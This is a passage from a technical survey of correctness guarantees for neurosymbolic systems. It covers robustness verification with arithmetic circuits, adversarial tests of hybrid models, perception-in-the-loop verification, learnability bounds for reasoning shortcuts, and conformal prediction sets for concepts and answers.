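| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Four combined outputs, even spread | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| Sequential, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Sequential, even spread | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |

van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed sequential model can handle both tasks. But it does so only with a different loss for each, so the designer must already know whether the data settle what the concepts mean. With the semantic loss, the sequential model was as overconfident about the differing digits as the independent one. Dropping the assumption makes honest uncertainty possible, and the loss still has to encourage it.

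The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The independence assumption does little harm unless the training data fail to determine the concepts, in which case it hides that failure. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement of hybrid systems. The assumption can make the network's confidence less useful as a warning that a concept may be wrong, but it doesn't weaken the guarantees by construction, which hold for any distribution over concepts.

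Such a warning would be valuable in driving. In an experiment in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, systems read concepts from dashcam images and used rules to derive the permitted actions. They were graded by F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100. DeepProbLog, which treats the concepts as independent, scored 63.7 on actions but only 10.4 on concepts, with a calibration error of 38.9 points. The diffusion model of van Krieken and colleagues predicts the concepts gradually, so later readings can depend on earlier ones. It scored 61.7 on actions and 18.5 on concepts, with a calibration error of 18.9 points. Its confidence was better calibrated than DeepProbLog's, but it still read the concepts too poorly for a rule about them to offer much protection on the road.

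## Verifying the robustness of networks combined with logic

A small change to the input of a hybrid system can change the concepts that the network detects, and therefore the answer, even though the rules stay fixed. A certificate for the answer therefore has to cover both the network and the rules. Manginas and colleagues describe their method as the first to do this for probabilistic logic with the kind of fast, incomplete bounds used to verify large networks.

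The method computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each answer over all inputs in the perturbation set. If the lower bound for one answer is above the upper bound for every other answer, no input in the set changes the answer. When the system only checks whether its outputs satisfy a rule, a lower bound above 50% is enough.

### Turning the rules into a circuit

In the driving example, a detector outputs the probability r of a red light and the probability c of a car in front. A second network outputs the probabilities a of accelerating and b of braking. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must always either accelerate or brake, but not both.

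The weighted model count adds up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy these rules. Braking satisfies them whatever the detector reports, while accelerating satisfies them only if there is neither a red light nor a car in front. The probability that the rules hold is therefore

p = b + a(1 − r)(1 − c)

For a = 0.3, b = 0.7, r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, this gives 0.724. The formula assumes that a and b are the two outputs of one softmax, so they add up to 1 and the network always chooses exactly one action. If accelerating and braking were independent concepts, the network could choose both or neither, and the same numbers would give 0.497.

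For larger sets of rules, a program finds the formula by knowledge compilation, which translates the rules into a circuit of sums and products, as in semantic probabilistic layers. Compilation can take a long time, but it happens only once. Training alone needs the count thousands of times, according to AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026).

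A verifier has a range for each concept's probability instead of a single value. Because p is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, its minimum and maximum occur where every probability is at one end of its range. With n concepts there are 2ⁿ such corners. The driving rule needs no search over them, because p always rises with a and b and always falls with r and c. But if the rule is that exactly one of two concepts is true, then p = u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v. Raising u raises p if v is below ½ and lowers it if v is above ½, so the end of u's range that maximizes p depends on v.

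In general the problem is harder than either searching or counting alone. Suppose some concepts can have any probability from 0 to 1 and the rest are fixed at ½. Maximising p then means finding truth values for the first group that satisfy the rules for as many truth values of the second group as possible. Each candidate in the search requires a count. Manginas and colleagues therefore call the exact computation NP^#P-hard, where the superscript means that the search can use a solver for counting problems. The published version of the same paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), states that a yes/no version of the problem is NP^PP-complete. PP is the class of yes/no questions about counts, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Compiling the rules makes each count fast but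 doesn't remove the search.

### Dependencies that the bounds lose

Suppose a verifier has shown that r and c lie in [0.1, 0.2], a in [0.3, 0.4] and b in [0.6, 0.7] (the figures are invented for illustration). Treating the four ranges separately gives

lowest p = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.792

highest p = 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.024

No probability can be 1.024. The upper limit combines b = 0.7 with a = 0.4, which add up to 1.1, whereas the outputs of a softmax always add up to 1. Replacing b by 1 − a gives

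p = 1 − a · (1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))

and p now lies between 0.856 and 0.943. The new range is less than half as wide, although the bounds on the networks are the same. A more careful search over the corners could not have achieved this, because 0.792 and 1.024 are the exact extremes for the four separate ranges. Those ranges simply allow combinations that no image can produce.

The same problem affects the relation between the two networks. Both receive the same image, so a change that lowers the detector's confidence that a light is red may also make the other network more or less likely to brake. Whether the car can break the rule depends on this relation, and separate ranges do not capture it.

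Interval arithmetic gives even looser bounds when a concept appears in several places in the circuit. If the rule is that exactly one of two concepts is true, and u and v both lie in [0.4, 0.6], the exact range of p is [0.48, 0.52]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.32, 0.72] because it bounds each term separately, which allows u = 0.4 in one term and u = 0.6 in the other.

### One graph for the network and the rules

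An ordinary verifier can process an arithmetic circuit as a few more neural network layers, so it doesn't have to distinguish the logic from the networks. Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the networks' outputs and save the result as a single graph in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. They then run auto_LiRPA, an existing program for computing bounds, on the whole graph.

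Manginas and colleagues used only interval bounds in their experiments, so joining the parts preserved none of the dependencies described above. Joining them mainly saved the team from writing a new verifier. Linear bounds could track some dependencies from the image to the answer, and the team plans to try tighter bounds.

Their first experiment added several handwritten digits, read by a convolutional network with 98% accuracy. They compared intervals throughout with a variant that used intervals for the network and the Gurobi solver for exact bounds on the symbolic part. With changes of up to ε = 0.001 per pixel, the two methods verified these shares of the test cases:

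| Digits in the sum | Intervals throughout | Exact bounds on the symbolic part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The method requiring less computation lost at most 1.64 percentage points. Most of the decline from two digits to five would occur even if the logic were handled perfectly. If each digit independently had a 95% chance of being certifiable, all digits would be certifiable in 90% of two-digit sums and 77% of five-digit sums, close to the values in both columns.

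The difference in running time was much larger. The interval method, using a single processor thread, finished every experiment within its 72-hour limit, including those with six digits and ε = 0.01. Gurobi could use up to 1,024 threads, but at ε = 0.01 it completed none of the cases with five or six digits. Manginas and colleagues also timed Marabou, an exact verifier based on SMT solving. It could not process the complete system, and took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone.

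For the driving experiment, they took 3,143 frames from dashcam videos, each with 230,400 input values. The detector was 97.2% accurate and the network that chose the action 96.3%. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame:

| ε | Frames verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

All of these changes are smaller than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The largest ε is a quarter of a step and the smallest is about one four-hundredth, so each perturbation set contains only one such file, the original. The experiment shows that the computation is feasible for large inputs, but the guarantees are still too small to provide useful protection. The zero in the last row could be due to loose bounds rather than failures of the networks, since both had ordinary training and interval bounds are very loose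 for such networks. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training to allow much larger changes.

As with any rule about what the detector reports, the certificate can also hold when the detector is wrong. If the detector misses a red light, with r = c = 0.05 and a = 0.9, then p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.91, and a verifier could certify this frame even though the car drives through the light.

### Verifiers that accept richer specifications

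Earlier work on hybrid systems used exact solvers. According to Manginas and colleagues, Akintunde and others (2020) verified groups of agents that combine neural perception with conventional control rules by translating the problem into an MILP. Their specification language, alternating-time temporal logic, can express whether some agents can bring about a result whatever the others do. It can't express probabilistic reasoning, and the solver limits the size of the networks it can verify.

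Nobody can define a stop sign as a list of conditions on pixels, so a verifier can't directly check that a car brakes at every stop sign. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses a second network, g, in place of the definition. The property becomes "if g detects a stop sign, then the driving network f brakes". It refers only to the outputs of the two networks, and Marabou can check it after small modifications.

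Xie and colleagues tested their tool on 2,200 verification tasks with digits and traffic signs. For all the traffic-sign networks, it proved that whenever g detects a certain sign, f names the same sign. It ran out of time on one task and found counterexamples in the rest. The proved property holds for all possible inputs, which is much more than local robustness requires. But the networks had at most 105 hidden units each, and the traffic signs were only 16 by 16 pixels. The property would also hold trivially if g never detected its sign, so how informative the proof is depends on how accurate g is. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f so that the two don't share errors, and suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

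Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, verify complete programs that contain a network. Their approach divides the proof into three parts:

1. A person proves, in a proof assistant, that the program is safe with any network that has a certain property, stated in meaningful units such as metres.
2. A translation turns this property into one about the raw numbers that enter and leave the network.
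3. A verifier proves that the trained network has the translated property.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, the proof about the rules assumes a property of the network, and a separate proof establishes that property. The second proof is the difficult part, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. Proof assistants are poorly suited to properties that involve thousands of raw inputs, and network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary unit conversions. Without a tool for this step, people write the property separately for training, verification and the final proof, and have to trust that all three versions agree.

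Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. Let s be the latest sensor reading of the car's distance from the centre, t the previous reading, and u the network's change to the sideways speed. The network must satisfy

−1.25 < u + 2s − t < 1.25, whenever s and t are between −3.25 and 3.25

This is because 2s − t is where the car would be one step later if it kept drifting at the same rate. Each reading may be off by up to 0.25, which can shift this estimate by up to 0.75, and the wind may change by up to 1. The car is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so it stays on the road. Its next reading is then below 3.25 in size, so the same argument applies to the next step.

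The network receives its readings on a scale from 0 to 1, as x₀ = (s + 4)/8 and x₁ = (t + 4)/8. The condition becomes

2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + u < 5.25, whenever x₀ and x₁ are between 0.09375 and 0.90625

Someone checking the second version by eye could easily miss a wrong number, and the verifier would then prove the wrong property. Vehicle generates the second version from the first, along with a loss function for training and a statement for the proof assistant Agda. It also records a fingerprint of the network file, so that retraining the network invalidates the old proof.

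Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first complete proof of its kind to combine a network verifier with a proof assistant. They call the car a toy example, and its controller has just three layers. Vehicle can pass on only properties that Marabou supports, which excludes non-linear conditions and statements such as "for every wind there is a steering command". Agda accepts Marabou's result without checking it, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program. Vehicle also has no way to define a red light or a pedestrian in an image. Specification networks like those of Xie and colleagues could provide such definitions, but the result would then depend on how accurate those networks are.

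### What attacks reveal

Measuring how hybrid systems respond to attacks is easier than proving that no attack exists. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, compared purely neural systems with hybrids written in Scallop, a logic language that allows training through the rules. Scallop saves computation by keeping only the k most probable ways of deriving each answer. These are the results for k = 3, where "lost" is the share of the original accuracy that an attack removed:

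| Task | Neural: accuracy | Neural: lost | Hybrid: accuracy | Hybrid: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5% | 18.1% | 97.8% | 6.6% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% | 99.1% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| Counting 3s and 4s in 5 images | 97.5% | 31.4% | 98.1% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 77.2% | 97.2% | 71.3% | 94.3% |
| Leaf species | 86.3% | 60.0% | 81.8% | 70.5% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 66.4% | 84.8% | 86.9% |
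| Connected dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 71.3% | 73.4% | 99.0% |

The hybrids were more robust than the neural systems when the program contained an exact operation such as addition. An attacker could then change only how the network read the digits, whereas a learned version of addition could also be attacked. The five-digit comparison is less informative because the neural system had hardly learned the task. On leaves and spoken words, the hybrids were more vulnerable, so adding rules doesn't always make a system more robust.

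The Pathfinder hybrid was supposed to mark dots and the lines connecting them, then use logic to decide whether a path joined the dots. When Richards and colleagues inspected its concepts, they found that it signaled its answer by switching a single dot on or off in the same place in every image. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong use of the concepts that still gives the right answers in training. They could detect the problem because the concepts were readable; the hybrid's normal accuracy had not revealed it. The hybrid lost almost all of its accuracy under attack.

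A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, since a stronger attack might succeed. Still, these results suggest that current certificates are loose. For sums of three digits, the hybrid kept about 91% accuracy under attacks with ε = 0.03, while Manginas and colleagues could verify 86% of cases at ε = 0.001. The comparison is rough because the networks were different.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* analyses in theory how attacks on the concept network affect the answers computed by a probabilistic circuit. In general, the weighted model count implies that if an attack moves at most a share t of the probability between combinations of concepts, the probability of any answer changes by at most t. With fixed rules, the logic can't amplify the change, so a robust concept network is enough to keep the answer probabilities stable.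 The most probable answer may still change if the top two answers were nearly tied.

### Perception inside a control loop

A car or aircraft runs its perception network many times a second, and each reading affects where the vehicle is when the next image arrives. Verifying this feedback loop directly would require a mathematical model of how every position looks to the camera, in all weather and light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the camera and network with a table. For each true position, the table gives the probability of each possible reading, estimated from labelled images. Combining the table with the controller and a model of the vehicle's motion produces a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with known probabilities. Existing programs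 can compute its probability of failure, regardless of the network's size.

They applied this to TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues built a separate table for each. The aircraft fails if it strays too far from the line. If it starts on the line, facing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 90%, the worst-case failure probabilities over two periods of 20 steps are:

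| First period, second period | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

Averaging over all images, as earlier work did, would have hidden that the system works fairly well in good light but very badly in the dark.

The order of light and dark periods is usually unknown in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore use a rule for chaining guarantees. Suppose that some condition on the starting state limits the failure probability in each kind of period to ε, and that the condition holds again at the end if nothing has failed. Then k periods in any order fail with probability at most

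1 − (1 − ε)^k

In their small example, the probability of failure in a period is 20% from one state and 10% from the other, and the condition is that neither state has an initial probability above 70%. They give ε as 15%, but their numbers allow 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%. With ε = 17%, the limit for ten periods is 84%, slightly above the exact worst case of 80%.

These calculations are exact for the Markov chain, but the chain only approximates the real system. The probabilities in the table are estimated from a finite number of images, without confidence intervals. The chain also treats readings as independent given the position, but consecutive images share the same glare or dirt on the lens, which makes several misreadings in a row much more likely than the chain predicts.

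Another way to connect perception to a proof is to bound the perception errors. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, then computes every state that the system could reach if its errors stayed within the bound. If none of those states is unsafe, the system is safe with the confidence of the bound. The bound is larger in states where perception is less reliable, instead of using the worst error everywhere. In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, these bounds gave much smaller sets of reachable states than bounds that depended only on time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a genetic algorithm that divides the states into regions to tighten the bounds, and reports less conservative results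 than earlier methods in two case studies.

The proof applies only if the bound on perception holds at every step, so the union bound weakens with each step, as it did with each extra digit in a sum. A useful guarantee for a long journey therefore requires either much higher confidence at each step or calibration on complete journeys, and both need more data.

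## Statistical guarantees for networks combined with logic

A bound on perception errors requires someone to know the true concepts, and most hybrid systems never see them. Their training data pair images with final answers only, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Such a system can go wrong in two ways, and He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define a risk for each. Let f(x) be the concept that the network reads off an image x, and g(x) the true one. Then

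answer risk = P(the rules, applied to f's readings, do not give the true answer)

concept risk = P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

For digit sums, the answer risk is the share of new digit pairs whose predicted sum is wrong, and the concept risk is the share of new digits that the network misclassifies.

The held-out test bound and the union bound over finitely many candidates apply unchanged to the answer risk, because the network and the rules together form one function from images to answers. But these bounds use only the answers, and many rules give the same answer for several combinations of concepts.

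### Every sum right and every digit wrong

Suppose that every training pair has one even and one odd digit, and that the network swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. Each even digit then comes out one too high and each odd digit one too low. A 4 and a 7 become a 5 and a 6, which still add to 11. If new pairs also have one even and one odd digit, the answer risk is zero and the concept risk is 100%. A test on 10,000 fresh pairs would find no errors and would correctly guarantee, with 99% confidence, an answer risk below 0.05%.

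More data of the same kind can't rule out the swapped reading. If the network reads all images of a digit alike, it gets every sum right only when it reads each even digit as c too high and each odd digit as c too low, with the same c for all digits. Since 0 can't be read as less than 0 and 8 can't be read as more than 9, c is 0 or 1. The data therefore allow exactly two readings, the correct one (c = 0) and the swapped one (c = 1). Pairs of equal digits rule out the swapped reading, because it turns two 0s into two 1s and gives the sum 2 instead of 0.

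The swapped digits are a reasoning shortcut, like the single dot in the Pathfinder hybrid. A shortcut does no harm when only the answers matter and the data are similar. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a shortcut can cause harm when the rules change. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so a network that confuses the two still stops every time. If the same network is used in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it will then drive on even when a pedestrian is in the road.

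### Learning as a puzzle with one solution

He and Li give a test for whether answers determine the concepts. They assume that the network already sorts images perfectly into L groups, one for each concept, so only the names of the groups are missing. Finding the names is then a problem with one variable per group, L possible values per variable, and one constraint per training example. They call this the derived constraint satisfaction problem, and a standard solver can list its solutions.

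If there is exactly one solution, the task is learnable, meaning that enough data will bring the concept risk as low as one likes. If there are several, all of them have zero answer risk, and no amount of data can tell them apart. For learnable tasks, the theorem asks for

N > (1/κ) · ln(|B|/ε)

training examples, where B is the set of possible concept sequences, κ is the probability of the rarest one, and ε is the permitted concept risk.

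The proof uses another union bound. A given sequence is absent from N examples with probability at most (1 − κ)^N, which is at most e^(−κN), so some sequence is absent with probability at most |B| · e^(−κN). Once every sequence has appeared, a network that makes no training errors must have found the only solution. The formula has no separate confidence parameter, but the proof supports the clearer statement that the concept risk is zero with probability at least 1 − ε.

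For two digits drawn uniformly at random, |B| = 100 and κ = 1/100, so the formula gives about 920 pairs for ε = 0.01, though ten pairs that combine a 0 with each digit are enough for a unique solution. This gap grows quickly with longer inputs. Two four-digit numbers have 10⁸ possible sequences, so the formula gives 2.3 billion examples, but He and Li trained networks on sums of this length with a sample size of 30,000.

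The formula has no term for the network's capacity because the assumption of perfect grouping makes one unnecessary. Misreading a single 7 violates that assumption. He and Li pretrained their networks so that similar images would cluster, and they leave wider classes of networks as an open problem. They also prove that the guarantee fails without some restriction on the network. If some answer fits two concept sequences, a sufficiently flexible network can have zero answer risk and still misread concepts, for example by reading one particular pair of images, a 2 and a 3, as a 1 and a 4.

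When the puzzle has several solutions, suppose they disagree on d of the L concepts. He and Li bound the average concept risk over all solutions by d/L. If the answer is the sum of two digits modulo 9 (the remainder after division by 9), the network can swap 0 and 9, so d/L is 2/10, or 20%. For the pairs of even and odd digits it is 100%. A single training run can have a higher risk than this average. The proof also assumes that every concept makes up an equal share of the images. If 0s and 9s made up 60% of all digits, swapping them would give a concept risk of 60%, and the average over the two solutions would be 30%, above the 20% bound.

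Two tasks that are each ambiguous can determine the concepts when a network learns them together. For example, sums modulo 3 alone leave all ten digits undetermined, and so do sums modulo 4. Sums modulo 3 fix each digit's remainder modulo 3, while sums modulo 4 allow either the correct remainders modulo 4 or a shift of all of them by 2. A wrong reading that satisfies both tasks would have to shift every digit by 6 modulo 12, but this would turn 4 into 10, which is not a digit, so only the correct reading remains. Sums modulo 2 and modulo 3 together are not enough, because the network can still swap 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9.

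He and Li's experiments agree with the theory. They used images of handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters, house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects, with each class standing for a digit, and repeated every experiment five times. In tasks with a unique solution, networks that learned the right answers also learned the right concepts. In tasks with high disagreement, the concept risk stayed high as the sample grew. Training on sums modulo 3 and 4 together resolved the ambiguity, but training on sums modulo 2 and 3 did not.

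### Two other theories

A theorem from 2023 by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, which Marconato and colleagues restate, allows for ordinary misreadings. The network reads k images one at a time with the same function. The rules must be k-unambiguous, which means that k copies of one concept never give the same answer as k copies of another. Addition qualifies because 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 differ. The question whether two bits differ does not, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 give the same answer, and a network can then have zero answer risk while misreading every image. For rules that qualify, as the answer risk approaches zero,

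concept risk ≤ constant · (answer risk)^(1/k)

To see where the root comes from, suppose that the network reads a 3 as a 5 with probability q. If the images are independent, it reads a pair of 3s as a pair of 5s with probability q², and the sum is then wrong. The answer risk is therefore at least q² times the frequency of such pairs. For ten equally common digits there are 90 possible confusions, and adding them up (a calculation made here) gives

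concept risk ≤ √(90 · answer risk)

An answer risk of 1% then guarantees only that the concept risk is below 95%. Guaranteeing a concept risk below 5% would require an answer risk under 0.003%. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for misreadings that nearly always cancel. The number of training examples the theorem requires grows at least as fast as 1/ε^k. It also depends on the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes, so this theory does account for the network's capacity.

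The argument requires examples in which all k concepts are equal. The pairs of even and odd digits include none, so the swapped reading remains possible there even though addition is 2-unambiguous. He and Li object that such examples are not valid inputs in many tasks; a Sudoku row, for instance, can't contain nine 5s.

*Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) reports that Tsamoura and others have since bounded the risk for each concept separately, without requiring unambiguous rules. Tsamoura and others' analysis shows that rules can make some concepts harder to learn than others even when all are equally common. For example, when two digits are labeled only with their sum, a sum of 0 identifies both digits, while a sum of 9 leaves ten possible pairs.

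Yang and others (2024), whose analysis Marconato and colleagues restate, study the shortcut risk, which is the concept risk minus the answer risk. They measure both risks by the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the truth, so the loss from a confident mistake has no upper limit. They measure the rules by knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that an answer rules out. It reaches its maximum, one less than the number of combinations, only if every answer fits a single combination. Whenever it is lower, some network has zero answer risk and infinite shortcut risk.

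Two uniformly random digits have 100 combinations, of which an average of 6.7 give the correct sum. The knowledge complexity is therefore 93.3, below the maximum of 99, so by this theorem digit addition has shortcuts. It is learnable under both Wang's theorem and He and Li's. These results are compatible because Yang's network can take both images at once and classify a 2 differently depending on the other digit, whereas the other networks must classify each image separately. Yang and others also give an upper bound on the shortcut risk, but He and Li note that this work provides no general way to decide which tasks are learnable.

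### Which remedies come with proofs

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to count shortcuts. The count is the number of maps from true to predicted concept combinations that keep all training answers right, minus one for the correct map. If M combinations share an answer and the network may map them freely, they contribute a factor of M^M. When the task is to tell whether two bits differ, there are 2² · 2² = 16 maps, or 15 shortcuts. If the network reads each bit separately with the same function, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. For sums of two digits, with all pairs present in training, the same restriction reduces the count from about 5 × 10⁷⁸ (calculated here) to zero.

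Bortolotti and others proved in 2025 that if the count is zero, a system that fits the answers perfectly on unlimited data also reads every concept correctly. The overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues restates this theorem. It requires that the system always be less sure of an answer when it hedges between two concept combinations with different answers than when it commits to one of them. Probabilistic logic systems such as DeepProbLog satisfy this condition.

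Any remedy that provably reduces the number of reasoning shortcuts to zero therefore comes with a guarantee. Reading concepts separately and combining tasks can both do this. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) provides a program that lists every reading the rules allow, and a second that adds constraints until only the intended reading is left. The paper proves both programs correct, assuming that someone can state the intended reading and that it assigns exactly one concept to each group of images.

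In one of the paper's examples, four groups of images show the digits 0 to 3. The only constraints are that the digits assigned to the groups for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do those assigned to the groups for 1 and 2. If each group must get a different digit, eight assignments satisfy these constraints. Labelling the group for 1 leaves two assignments (the paper's figure of four is correct only if two groups may share a digit), and labelling the group for 0 as well leaves one. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. In the worst case, every ambiguous group needs a label.

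Takemura and colleagues also show that checking only for swaps of two values can miss shortcuts. Suppose (the example is not theirs) that three groups stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say only that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, modulo 3. Swapping any two values breaks these rules, but reading the groups as 1, 2 and 0 satisfies them. A proposed shortcut is easy to check, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and counting shortcuts is #P-complete.

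Concept labels can also provide a guarantee without any theory of shortcuts. If a network correctly classifies 100 fresh labelled digits, the held-out test bound limits its concept risk to 4.5% with 99% confidence, whatever the rules are. Labels are expensive, so several methods try to use few or none. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, which are representative examples of each concept, and shows that this greatly reduces the number of shortcuts, provided that the network's internal representations of the images form clusters.

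Other remedies have weaker support. Requiring the network to redraw the image from its concepts would not rule out the swapped digits, since the part that draws can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives a 1. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss the limits of this remedy and of concept labels. Extra rules may not help. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. Takemura and colleagues describe that paper's remedy as empirical. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds background knowledge about how concepts relate, and finds gains only when this knowledge resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave open.

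If nothing resolves the ambiguity, the system can at least report it by giving the possible readings equal probability. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) also describes equal probabilities as the ideal in this case.

### Coverage for concepts and answers together

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds for any network, so it survives a shortcut. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, use it to produce a set of answers and a set of concept combinations that agree with each other. Their method, COCOCO, has three steps:

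1. Build a conformal set of answers with error rate α.
2. For each of the k concepts, build a conformal set with error rate β/k, and form all combinations of their members. By the union bound, these include the true combination with probability at least 1 − β.
3. Delete every combination whose answer is not in the answer set, and every answer that no combination in the concept set produces.

Suppose the set for the first digit is {1, 7}, the set for the second is {2, 8}, and the answer set is {9, 10}. The four combinations add up to 3, 9, 9 and 15. COCOCO keeps (1, 8) and (7, 2) because their sum is in the answer set, and it removes 10 from the answer set because no combination produces it. One pass is always enough, because the answer to every remaining combination also remains.

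The original sets both contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α − β. When they do, and the rules are correct, the true combination produces the true answer, so neither is deleted. With α = β = 0.1, the revised sets therefore have coverage of at least 80%.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO on eight datasets and report four in detail. In the chest X-ray task, the answer is the number of symptoms present. In RIVAL-10, visual attributes determine the type of object, and in the restaurant reviews, opinions on four aspects determine the overall rating. MNIST-EvenOdd consists of digit sums chosen to cause shortcuts. The network was DeepProbLog, which learned the first three tasks with concept labels and the last without. These are averages over ten runs with α = β = 0.1:

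| Task | Single prediction: all concepts right | Concept set before deletion: size, coverage | Concept set after deletion: size, coverage | Answer set: size, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 47% | 5.30, 91% | 2.90, 83% | 1.60, 88% |
| RIVAL-10 | 43% | 6.33, 92% | 5.85, 84% | 1.20, 89% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 75.06, 90% | 53.49, 83% | 2.31, 87% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 13% | 100, 100% | 12.13, 90% | 1.55, 90% |

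The "before" column comes from an earlier method by Ramalingam and others, which revises only the answers. Deletion lowers concept coverage by 7 to 10 points, because when an answer set misses the true answer, deletion can also remove the true concepts.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the network's digit predictions did not help narrow the sets. They were so often confidently wrong that calibration had to include all 100 pairs of digits. The 12 pairs left on average are all those whose sum is in the answer set, so concepts and answers have the same coverage. The guarantee holds despite the shortcut, but the sets provide little information about either digit.

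The rules for RIVAL-10 are incomplete. Dogs and horses have the same attributes in the data, as do cars and trucks, so the rules recover the right class from the true attributes only 80% of the time. This lowers the guaranteed answer coverage to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 62%, though the measured coverage is 89%.

A doctor may prefer to limit the length of the list and see what coverage that allows. A variant of COCOCO does this with e-values, which are scores whose average is at most 1 for the true candidate. By Markov's inequality, such a score exceeds 1/α with probability at most α. The error rates can depend on the calibration scores, in which case the guarantee holds on average over the rates chosen. For the X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues allowed at most two answers and five concept combinations. The answer sets contained 1.80 answers on average, with 91% coverage against a guarantee of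 82%. The concept sets contained 3.57 combinations on average, with 89% coverage against a guarantee of 77%.

Both versions need true concept labels for calibration, which are usually unavailable in training. The calibration examples must also be exchangeable with later inputs, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the ambulance. Forming all combinations takes time exponential in the number of concepts, which Bortolotti and colleagues describe as a bottleneck for large concept spaces such as those of dashcam images.

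## Why guarantees for hybrid systems are scarce

The results in the last three sections come from a few papers, and the teams behind two of them believe that theirs was the first of its kind. Whether researchers have neglected guarantees for hybrid systems depends partly on which systems one counts as hybrid.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) compares systems on four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. An assurance is evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. The assurance scale runs from weak, for networks trained without any requirements, to strong, for networks whose architecture enforces them. Chiatti and colleagues call it a "core open challenge" to balance assurances against their limits and the resources they require in large systems. They consider assurances the hardest of the four for industrial products, in which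 programmers connect separate networks with ad hoc code. The scales are qualitative, so researchers can't yet use them to measure progress.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out an agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that rely on large general-purpose models. It lists four gaps. Precise specifications are rare, and symbols may not match the physical world. Engineers have no accepted way to combine evidence about the parts into a claim about the whole system. A certificate issued before deployment may no longer hold once the model or its surroundings change.

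A certificate for the region around one photograph and a bound on the average error can't be combined into a single claim about a car. Zheng and colleagues warn against merging such evidence into one confidence score.

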